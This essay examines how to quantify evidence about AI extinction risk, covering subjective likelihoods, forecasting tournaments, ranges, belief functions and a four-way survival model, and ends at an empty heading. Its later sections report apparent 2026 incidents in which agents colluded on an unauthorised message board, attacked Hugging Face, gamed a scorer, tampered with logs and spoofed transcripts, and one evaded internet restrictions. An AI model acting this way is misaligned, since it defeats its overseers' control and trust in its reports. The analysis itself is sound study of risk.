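Matrices, adjectives and decibels can make an analysis easier to check if the reasons and inputs are visible, but they can't supply a likelihood that the analyst doesn't have. No one has shown that using decibels leads to more accurate conclusions about politics, where the right answer is often unavailable. It would be easier to test whether different people arrive at similar numbers. Fairfield and Charman propose that a panel agree on the background information, weigh the evidence separately, and then discuss it.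 If the panelists still disagree, they can report the average and the spread. A spread from 8 to 18 decibels would mean that they agree on which hypothesis the evidence favors, but that their likelihood ratios range from about 6 to 63.

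## Personal estimates, ranges and belief functions

A panel whose likelihood ratios range from 6 to 63 has no shared model behind its numbers. Each panelist is stating *personal likelihoods*, which express her own degree of belief in the evidence, assuming a hypothesis is true. Ranges and belief functions are two other ways to put numbers on evidence without a model.

### Asking for a price

Subjective Bayesians regard every probability as somebody's degree of belief, so they think people can supply a likelihood for any evidence and hypothesis they understand. We can find someone's P(e given h) by offering her a ticket that pays £1 if e happens, and promising to refund the price if h turns out to be false. The price in pounds that seems fair to her is her likelihood. She can name one without a model, starting by noticing that 1p would be a bargain and 99p a bad deal. If h is human extinction,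 nobody would be left to pay her, but we can still ask whether e, supposing h, seems more or less probable to her than drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them red.

Her prices also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she thinks 20p is fair for a ticket that pays £1 if there is a catastrophe, and 70p for one that pays £1 if there isn't. Someone can buy both from her for 90p, and she will have to pay out £1 whatever happens, so she is certain to lose 10p. De Finetti and others used examples like this, called Dutch books, to argue that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability.

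Norton replies that she may refuse to bet, or may have no price at which she would accept either side. He also cites Alan Hájek's observation that a generous bookmaker could use the same mismatched prices to guarantee her a profit, here by selling her both tickets for 90p. His deeper complaint is that the argument replaces the question of whether the fossil record supports the theory of evolution with the question of how to keep our bets consistent.

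That complaint seems right, since Nina and Paul were both consistent and still disagreed about the AI agent's escape. The betting argument gives good reason to think a person can nearly always produce a likelihood, but it gives no reason for anyone else to adopt that person's likelihood.

### Working backwards from a forecast

Forecasters seldom state likelihoods, but they often say how an event would change their minds, and we can recover a likelihood ratio from that. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and would raise it to 20% if a certain event happened. Her odds would go from 1/9 to 1/4, so

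likelihood ratio = (1/4) / (1/9) = 2.25

If she also gives the event a 30% chance of happening, we can work out both likelihoods:

P(e given catastrophe) = 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 0.6

P(e given no catastrophe) = 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.9 ≈ 0.27

This can expose inconsistent forecasts. If she gave the event a 60% chance, the first likelihood would be 1.2, which is impossible. But the ratio can't justify her 20%, because we calculated it from the 20%.

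### The sceptics and the concerned

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected many such forecasts. In 2022 it ran a tournament for *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and experts on catastrophic risks. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

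The forecasters may have disagreed because they hadn't talked enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 in which 22 people discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were researchers whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Participants read background material, debated online, and met in pairs for video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

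The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, because each group summarised the other's arguments well in a survey afterwards.

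The participants and organisers proposed about 250 events before 2030 that might change people's minds, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The ratios below are rough calculations from the groups' median answers. Each ratio compares a group's odds of catastrophe if the event happens with its average risk across the event happening and not happening, weighted by how probable the group thinks the event is.

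| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: implied ratio | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1.1 | 1% | 9 |
| AI causes two disasters with large and increasing death tolls | 17% | 0.7 | 1.3% | 13 |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 2.5 | 0.2% | 1.6 |
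| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds about the risk | 6% | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 28% | 1.5 | 1% | 15 |

These figures need caution, because survey medians don't combine like one person's probabilities and the researchers inferred the risk if an event *doesn't* happen instead of asking for it. Still, the first row fits the sceptics' statement that they distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. A ratio of 9 is substantial evidence, but it raises their estimate of the risk only to 1%. The same event would hardly change the concerned group's estimate, although they gave it only a 25% chance of happening by 2030.

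Such a finding would bring the groups closer in odds but not in percentage points. On these medians, the concerned group's odds would go from about 280 times the sceptics' to 33 times, while the gap in percentage points would widen slightly, from about 23 to 24. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated the expected effect of learning the answer, averaged over the possible answers. For a typical pair with one person from each group, the gap would narrow from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. This was the best question they found for reducing disagreement.

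The deadly disasters in the second row would make the sceptics more worried and the concerned group less worried, perhaps because the concerned group expects disasters to make governments act. Those forecasts were meant to take about an hour's thought. When participants made quick forecasts of about ten minutes each on a question about such disasters, the concerned group's median rose to 37%, which implies a ratio of 1.8. Whether the extra time or some difference between the questions caused the reversal, the direction of a personal likelihood can be quite fragile.

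Participants may have been judging different events, because the evidence, like the hypothesis, can be true in several ways. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine an AI that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine an incident that only technically fits the question's wording.

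The sceptics could not consistently have expected any question to change their estimates much. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to have later, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. The small expected changes therefore follow partly from how confident people already were, and don't show that they were stubborn.

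### Were the forecasters any good?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, with superforecasters underestimating it more. The table shows the probabilities both groups gave to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests for language models.

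| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Here the hypotheses are the forecasts themselves, which give actual likelihoods for the results. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because all four depend on how fast language models improved, so a ratio between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 is more sensible.

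Even that doesn't show that the experts understood technology better in general, because they also expected cheaper green hydrogen and more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the superforecasters did, and were further from the truth on both. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than members of the public, but didn't beat simply extending the current trend.

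The accuracy results are weak evidence of who is right about extinction. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. In the 2023 study, sceptics and concerned participants gave similar chances that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%). They disagreed about what would happen then, which the accuracy scores don't measure.

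The results do weaken one argument for siding with the sceptics. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argues that if a complicated argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. But those records come mostly from geopolitical questions over periods of up to two years, and on AI the superforecasters did worse than the experts. The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. Some critics think governments should ignore estimates like these, but that objection is more about how to make decisions than about how to judge evidence.

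### When a range settles something

Someone who can't choose between two numbers can report both. If the chance of rain seems to be somewhere between 50% and 70%, reporting that range is more honest than reporting 60%. But as Norton points out, we can then no longer rank every pair of beliefs. For example, a probability of 30% to 70% is neither higher than, lower than, nor equal to one of 40% to 60%.

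The agent's escape had a ratio of 2.6 on Nina's weights and 0.55 on Paul's, so a reader who takes both seriously might report a range from 0.55 to 2.6. Suppose three different pieces of evidence each have this range, and are independent once we know whether AI will cause extinction. Then

lowest total = 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17

highest total = 2.6 × 2.6 × 2.6 ≈ 17.6

More evidence of this kind widens the reader's range. If she starts at 10%, her estimate is between 6% and 22% after the first piece of evidence, and between 2% and 66% after all three. With ten such pieces, the combined likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 14,000.

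The extremes would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated, because some of the true ratios would be high and others low. But the range comes from a disagreement about how AI works, and if Nina is right about that, the higher ratio may be correct every time.

A range can still settle a question. If it lies entirely above 1, the evidence favours the hypothesis wherever in the range the true ratio lies, and more evidence of the same kind strengthens the case. Three ratios between 1.2 and 5 multiply to something between 1.7 and 125. A strong piece of evidence can also outweigh several uncertain ones. If a fourth item had a ratio between 50 and 200, the combined ratio for all four would be at least 86.

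A range of likelihood ratios that includes 1 can still be enough to make a decision that depends only on whether the final probability is above some threshold. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a ratio between 0.17 and 17.6 gives a final probability between 0.02% and 1.7%. Someone who would change her plans only above 5% doesn't need a narrower range. But people also disagree about the prior. If it ranges from the sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, the same ratios give final probabilities from 0.02% to 81%.

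The ends of a range are also personal judgments. Nobody has a model that rules out 0.5 and allows 0.55, so giving two numbers instead of one doesn't solve the problem of where the numbers come from. How people use the range matters too. If someone says a risk is either one in a billion or one in ten and averages the two with equal weight, they get 5%, and the lower figure has practically no effect on the result.

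### A die with three unseen sides

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger part for AI catastrophe. He recommends *belief functions*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. A belief function counts the evidence for a claim and the evidence against it separately, and leaves the rest as ignorance.

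Lohn's example is a six-sided die. We have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. How sure should we be that the next roll will show a star?

- One side definitely has a star, so the *belief* in a star is 1/6.
- Two sides definitely don't, so the *plausibility* of a star, which is 1 minus the belief in its absence, is 4/6.
- One of the three sides we have seen has a star, so we might estimate the *probability* at 1/3.

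He writes the first two answers as a triplet (C, N, I), where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6).

Lohn calculates the probability of AI catastrophe from each triplet as C/(C + N), so (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) both give 25%, the concerned group's starting figure. The first triplet describes someone who thinks she knows everything relevant and considers catastrophe fairly improbable, while the second describes someone who knows almost nothing. The sceptics and the concerned group could even have the same belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics' triplet were (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the concerned group's were (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998), their probabilities would be 0.1% and 25%, but they would disagree only about the case *against* catastrophe and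 how much they didn't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups held these beliefs, and nobody asked them.

He therefore suggests that policymakers who ask an expert for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

These are good questions, since they would at least separate a confident sceptic from someone who says 1% because she has no idea. The formula for turning the answers into a probability is less convincing. An expert with weak evidence for catastrophe and none against it might have the triplet (0.15, 0, 0.85), for which C/(C + N) is 100%. Lohn also says that the formula in effect treats ignorance as a 50% chance, but for the die that would give 1/6 plus half of 3/6, or 5/12, whereas the formula gives 1/3. The formula assumes that the unknown cases would divide in the same proportions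 as the known ones.

It is also hard to know what a C of 0.001 means. With a die, we can count the sides. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard. This justifies a belief of 0.8 in his guilt and none in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation isn't evidence either way. Belief here measures how far we can trust the source, and a court might know the witness's record. We have nothing similar to count or check for an argument about superintelligence. Lohn acknowledges that his numbers, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities.

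His two questions also leave out how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Nina would list the agent's escape as evidence for extinction, and Paul would list it as evidence against. They would have to settle that disagreement before they could fill in a shared triplet.

### Combining two experts

Belief functions come with rules for combining sources. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. To combine their triplets, we multiply each part of the first by each part of the second:

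1. If both parts support catastrophe, or one does and the other is ignorance, the product counts towards catastrophe.
2. Products that support "no catastrophe" work the same way.
3. If both parts are ignorance, the product counts as ignorance.
4. If one part supports catastrophe and the other "no catastrophe", the product is *conflict*.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to add up to 1. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead. The results depend heavily on what we assume about the experts' remaining 85% and 80%.

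| The rest of each expert's opinion is | Expert A | Expert B | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | (0.15, 0, 0.85) | (0.2, 0, 0.8) | (0.32, 0, 0.68) | (0.32, 0, 0.68) |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | (0.15, 0.85, 0) | (0.2, 0.8, 0) | (0.042, 0.958, 0) | (0.03, 0.68, 0.29) |
| As in the second row, but each expert is only 30% reliable | (0.045, 0.255, 0.7) | (0.06, 0.24, 0.7) | (0.078, 0.419, 0.503) | (0.076, 0.408, 0.516) |

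In the first row, two people who each have some reason to expect catastrophe make a stronger case together. In the second, the combined figure falls to 4.2%, below both experts' estimates. Lohn explains that the drop happens because each expert supplies independent evidence against a catastrophe.

But that explanation implicitly assumes a prior of 50%. When the experts assign no belief to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem with that prior, so an estimate of 15% or 20% counts as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts instead started at 10% and each saw different evidence that raised their estimate, their likelihood ratios are 1.6 and 2.25, both in favour of catastrophe, and together they raise the probability from 10% to 28%. Whether the right answer is 4% or 28% depends on the experts' starting estimates, which the triplets don't include.

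If both experts formed their opinions by reading the same articles, those opinions are not independent, and neither rule applies. For that case Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of average. With the triplets in the last row it gives (0.052, 0.248, 0.7), so the figure for catastrophe falls between the two experts' figures instead of above both.

### Zadeh's patient

Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, gave the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Suppose two doctors examine a patient. The first is 99% certain of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The second is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and multiplying their beliefs in it gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999, which falls on conflicting diagnoses, and scales the 0.0001 up to 1. The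 combined result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, although both doctors thought this very improbable.

Defenders reply that the inputs cause the problem. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero, and if both are right to rule those out, a tumour is the only possibility left. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer from the same numbers. If each doctor instead gives the other's diagnosis 1% and reduces her own to 98%, the combined probability of a tumour drops to 0.5%.

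Another reply allows for unreliable doctors, as Lohn does with his experts. If we trust each doctor only 90% and treat the other 10% as ignorance, belief is about 1% for a tumour and 47% each for meningitis and concussion. Yager's rule, applied to the original figures, assigns 0.0001 to a tumour and the rest to ignorance. This is safer, but with three or more sources the result can depend on the order in which we combine them.

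These replies show how the theory can avoid absurd results, and the first is right that nobody should say "impossible" lightly. But the answer then depends on which rule we choose and how much we trust each source, and we have little to guide either choice when forecasting extinction. Lohn accepts that the variety of rules, and the strange results some produce, are an important shortcoming.

### Can a probability express ignorance?

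Norton gives a more basic reason to look beyond probabilities. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, so a low probability always expresses disbelief. His example, taken from Shafer, is the claim that living beings orbit the star Sirius. If we know nothing about this and give it a low probability, we have to be nearly certain that there is no life there, which we don't know either.

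A probability of 50% can express ignorance about one claim and its negation, but three possibilities, such as no planets, lifeless planets and inhabited planets, can't each have 50%. If we are equally ignorant about all three and give each one third, the claim "there are planets" has a probability of two thirds, so we favour it without any evidence.

Norton concludes that in complete ignorance, "A", "B" and "A or B" should all have the same value, as long as none of them is certain or impossible. No probabilities can do this for a whole set of possibilities, because when A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the other two. Norton supports his conclusion with a thought experiment. Someone writes a sentence on a slip of paper and folds it, so we have no idea what it says. We then learn that the writer wrote the negation of what they intended. Our attitude to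 the sentence shouldn't change, so in complete ignorance we must give every claim the same value as its negation.

People who overlook this can draw remarkable conclusions without evidence. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that there is only one way for nothing to exist and infinitely many ways for something to exist, so the probability that something exists is 1. Norton calls such reasoning a fallacy because it turns ignorance about each possibility into near certainty that one of a long list of them is true.

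Norton also describes several Bayesian answers. A subjective Bayesian can say that a prior is only one person's starting point and isn't meant to represent the evidence. Norton thinks this is perhaps the most satisfactory answer, but it makes every prior somewhat arbitrary. Objective Bayesians look for a rule that selects a prior, such as spreading probability as evenly as possible, but an even spread over one list of possibilities is usually uneven over another. Many now call the resulting priors "noninformative" or "reference" priors instead of claiming that they represent ignorance.

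Others use a set of probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about life near Sirius can keep every probability from 0 to 1 in her set. Norton objects that this imitates his single value for ignorance in a complicated way, and that it still fails the folded-paper test when we apply it to all the claims at once.

A Bayesian could also deny that anyone is completely ignorant about a question they understand. Someone who knows what a planet is, and that life exists on at least one, knows something relevant. This is a good reply for the Sirius example and for AI, about which people know a great deal. But people still need a way to turn what they know into a probability such as 20% or 0.1%. Norton's argument seems to show that a probability can't express complete ignorance, but it doesn't follow that people should avoid probabilities when they have to make a decision.

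### Two urns

An example that Norton borrows from Daniel Ellsberg makes it easier to compare personal estimates, ranges and belief functions. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. The first holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the second could hold any mixture. Someone is about to draw a ball from each urn.

| Opinion about drawing red | 50 red, 50 black | Unknown mixture |
|---|---|---|
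| Personal estimate | 50% | 50% |
| Range | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Belief and plausibility | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

The personal estimate is the same for both urns. It would be the right number for choosing between a bet on red and a bet on black, but only the range and the belief function show that we know everything about one urn and nothing about the other.

The three methods differ, however, in how they update an earlier estimate. Suppose someone puts extinction at 10%, then hears about an incident at an AI company and has no idea how probable it was under either hypothesis. If she estimates both likelihoods at 0.5, the ratio is 1, and she stays at 10%. If she uses ranges, the ratio could be anything from zero to infinity, so her 10% becomes "anywhere from 0% to 100%" and she loses whatever she knew before. If she uses belief functions, the incident contributes the triplet (0, 0, 1),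 and Dempster's rule leaves her earlier triplet unchanged. Keeping the earlier estimate seems more sensible, although the range does show that someone who understood the incident might move a long way in either direction.

Suppose we draw red three times from the unknown urn, putting the ball back each time. Someone who began by giving every mixture the same probability now gives red a probability of about 80% on the next draw. Someone who began with the set of all possible probabilities has ruled out only an urn with no red balls, and her range is still practically 0% to 100%. Someone using a belief function can start from complete ignorance and still learn, because combining (0, 0, 1) with a new triplet gives the new triplet. But this also means the first expert she hears determines her whole opinion, however she arrived at that expert's triplet.

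## What the evidence about AI in 2026 supports

We can estimate fairly well how likely some events of 2026 would be under narrow hypotheses, such as "AI models are still improving quickly", but not under the extinction hypothesis itself. To judge how these events bear on the extinction hypothesis, we need to know where each narrow hypothesis fits into the argument about extinction.

### Four ways to survive

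In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, and they describe four ways that could happen.

| Way to survive | What happens | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops advancing | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Trends in what models can do |
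| Society halts it | Humanity bans research into more powerful AI | Training pauses and the continuing race |
| AI is aligned | Powerful AI has no goals that lead it to destroy humanity | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Oversight works | People reliably detect and disable AI that does have such goals | Simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra |

Destruction requires all four to fail. Its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, any of which saves humanity by landing heads. If all four are fair, the probability of destruction is

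0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

This is only an illustration, and other inputs give very different results. The total is 0.01% if each way has a 90% chance of working, and 66% if each has a 10% chance.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the probability of AI causing human extinction is at least 5%, and consider 0.01% far too optimistic. Someone who gives an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful must still be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would prevent extinction if it did, just to reach 5%. The arithmetic is right, but many people would accept both figures, so the argument depends on how serious the obstacles are to each way of avoiding extinction.

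"Destruction" here is also broader than extinction. It includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and it covers the next few thousand years.

### Fifty per cent is an assumption

Someone who knows nothing about the four ways might think that 50% for each is neutral. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the ways depend on each other. Once AI is everywhere, people will probably use AI to watch AI, which works only if the AI doing the watching is aligned. So if alignment has failed, much of oversight has failed with it. He also considers methods of oversight that amount to banning powerful AI, which are no use once a ban has failed. And there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Each change gives a different total:

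| Assumption | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|
| 50% for each of the four ways | 6.25% |
| Half of oversight depends on aligned AI | 9.4% |
| A third depends on aligned AI and a third on a ban | 10.4% |
| Four ways at 50%, plus one unknown way at 50% | 3.1% |
| Four ways at 50%, plus four unknown ways at 50% | 0.4% |

The coin model already allows for dependence, because each factor is the chance of failure given the earlier failures. Grossi's objection is to the 50%, and his own figures have the same weakness. He assumes that aligned AI guarantees oversight, so if each has a 50% chance overall, oversight never works without alignment, and the total is 12.5%. As with Bertrand's paradox about random lines, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

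From the last two rows, Grossi concludes that we can't sensibly give a number or even a range. The philosopher Leonard Dung draws the milder conclusion that the model gives only an upper limit. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that the limit is much too high. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. We can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and a friend who stays away probably has one of those reasons. But we can make that list because we know a lot about why people miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive powerful AI. The limit also holds only if the four probabilities are right, and the dependence Grossi describes could make them too optimistic.

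The model is therefore much better for sorting evidence than for producing a total.

### Is AI still advancing?

METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reports that this length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

These two rates are close to simple hypotheses. Over a year, the first implies 17-fold growth and the second 3.6-fold, while a plateau implies hardly any. If we knew the measurement error, we could calculate a likelihood ratio from a single new result, as with the starlight in 1919. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

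Other tests also count against a plateau at today's level. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges in attacking real software, though neither model solved any in the top category. We would expect that failure if there is a ceiling just below the top category, but also if the next model will solve some of those challenges.

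The overall trend of AI improvement has the same problem. "AI will keep improving until it is extremely powerful" and "AI will keep improving for five years and then stop" predict the same results today, so the trend's likelihood ratio for the two hypotheses is about 1. The trend can rule out only hypotheses that predict progress should already have levelled off.

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AI will soon be able to improve itself without human help. He acknowledges the progress. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which reportedly took up to 10,000 AI agents. In October it released hundreds more manuscripts. But he points out that such systems pursue objectives that people set, and asks what objective could have led a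 machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He also compares AI with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but haven't got them to sustain one another.

He is right that improving parts of an AI system is different from a process that keeps improving itself. A run of solved problems is probable whether or not such a process is near, so it is weak evidence for one. But his argument concerns only one route to dangerous AI. Cappelen and colleagues describe another, in which millions of AIs control much of the economy and many weapons, though none is cleverer than people or needs to invent general relativity.

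To infer extinction from the trend, we have to assume that the trend continues to a dangerous level and that the other three ways all fail. The trend is not evidence about those three ways.

### Is anyone stopping?

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports a larger pause in September, when OpenAI stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got round a restriction on internet access.

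These pauses are good evidence for the narrow hypothesis that a company will interrupt training after a serious incident. With more incidents, we could count how often companies pause and for how long. But survival through a ban requires nearly everyone to stop for thousands of years. We would expect a pause of a few weeks both from a society moving towards a ban and from a company repairing a fault before resuming.

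Rivals' behaviour is more informative. If the pauses were the start of a general halt, we would expect competitors to slow down too. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within about a week of OpenAI's pause. Klainerman describes OpenAI as still racing, despite warnings from its own researchers. This evidence favours the repair explanation, but only modestly, because even a successful ban would probably begin with one company or country.

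Cappelen and colleagues list three obstacles to a ban: people don't agree that AI threatens humanity, AI is very profitable, and nobody wants to stop alone. The first has become smaller, but the other two remain. Cappelen and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said "we don't have an emergency". By September 2026 he was calling for slower development of the most advanced models.

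They think an accident could help overcome these obstacles if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and the system can't easily be fixed. The Hindenburg disaster helped end the age of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody bans them. The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets the second condition, but it killed nobody. Researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), though people may still see the attack as a security problem with a technical solution.

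### What were the agents after?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

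Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR reconstructed the agents' motive as finding out how the scorer worked.

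The incident helps distinguish between two narrow hypotheses. One is that training has taught the agents to do almost anything for a high score, and the other is that they are schemers waiting for a chance to take power. An attack on the scorer is fairly probable under the first hypothesis and less probable under the second, because a schemer who attacked so conspicuously would risk getting caught. So the incident favours score-seeking over scheming, though a clumsy schemer might have done the same.

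Researchers could measure these likelihoods better by running the same agents in a sealed copy of the test with a different scorer and counting how often they attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists related questions METR wants answered, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. If the behaviour disappeared when OpenAI left out a few training runs, that would be evidence for a local fault over a general tendency.

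The evidence about motives has limits. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so an agent's record doesn't always show what the agent did. The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation* criticises the company for its very restrictive terms.

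Score-seeking could be dangerous in a far more capable agent, which might see control over people as the surest way to a high score. But for that to end in extinction, the score-seeking would have to survive later training and extend from a test to the outside world. The agent would also have to gain from destroying people and succeed in doing so.

In a related objection to *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Rory Svarc argues that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but they rarely wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter each other because they are roughly comparable in strength, and humanity may have no way to deter a superintelligence. That is a good reply if the AI is a superintelligence, but the July attack provides little evidence about whether one will exist.

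The attack also bears on a fifth way to survive, which Dung suggested and Cappelen and colleagues accept. In a world with many powerful AIs, the aligned ones might restrain the others. In July, hundreds of agents cooperated in breaking the rules, which is evidence against that idea. One agent refused to take part because it judged the plan malicious, but surviving this way would require aligned AIs to stop the others as well.

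A single incident can also make some ways of surviving more likely to work and others less likely. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that each of the original four works, and the attack lowers our confidence in alignment to 40%. The chance of extinction rises from 6.25% to 7.5%. If the attack also raises the chance of a ban to 60%, the chance of extinction falls to 6%. But Grossi argues that research slowed after nuclear accidents, which left us with older and less safe reactors, and a failed attempt to ban AI might similarly leave us worse at controlling it. If that lowers the chance that oversight works to 40%, the chance of extinction rises to 7.2%. These numbers are invented, but even the direction of the change depends on all three judgments.

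### Two readings of the attack

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that in her personal view the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". A commenter on a copy of the post suggested that the problem might be simpler: "the system is trying very hard to complete the task". Klainerman doesn't discuss the attack, but he calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone "irresponsible".

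Cotra and the commenter can both be right, because an agent can be trying hard to complete a task and its attack can still be a last warning. Their remarks bear on different parts of the likelihood ratio. If the attack was a last warning, then in the futures that end badly, visible failures come first, and later systems either hide their failures or do irreparable damage. Someone who gives such futures a lot of weight will think the attack fairly probable if AI causes extinction. The simpler explanation, that the agent was trying hard to complete its task, makes the attack fairly probable if humanity survives, because engineers may see many overeager agents before they build reliable ones.

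Suppose the attack had a probability of 0.5 in any future with early, visible failures and 0.1 in any other. Someone who expects such failures in 80% of futures that end in extinction and 30% of those that don't gets likelihoods of 0.42 and 0.22, a ratio of 1.9 in favour of extinction. If she swaps the two percentages, the ratio is 0.5, which favours survival. If she thinks visible failures are equally common in both kinds of future, the ratio is 1, and the attack shouldn't change her estimate.

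So those who expect catastrophe need to say how often such attacks would happen in a future that goes well, and those who doubt it need to say how often they would happen in one that goes badly. It doesn't help much for the first group to keep stressing how serious the attack was, or the second how ordinary its cause was, because this leaves those questions unanswered.

### Simulated attacks and real ones

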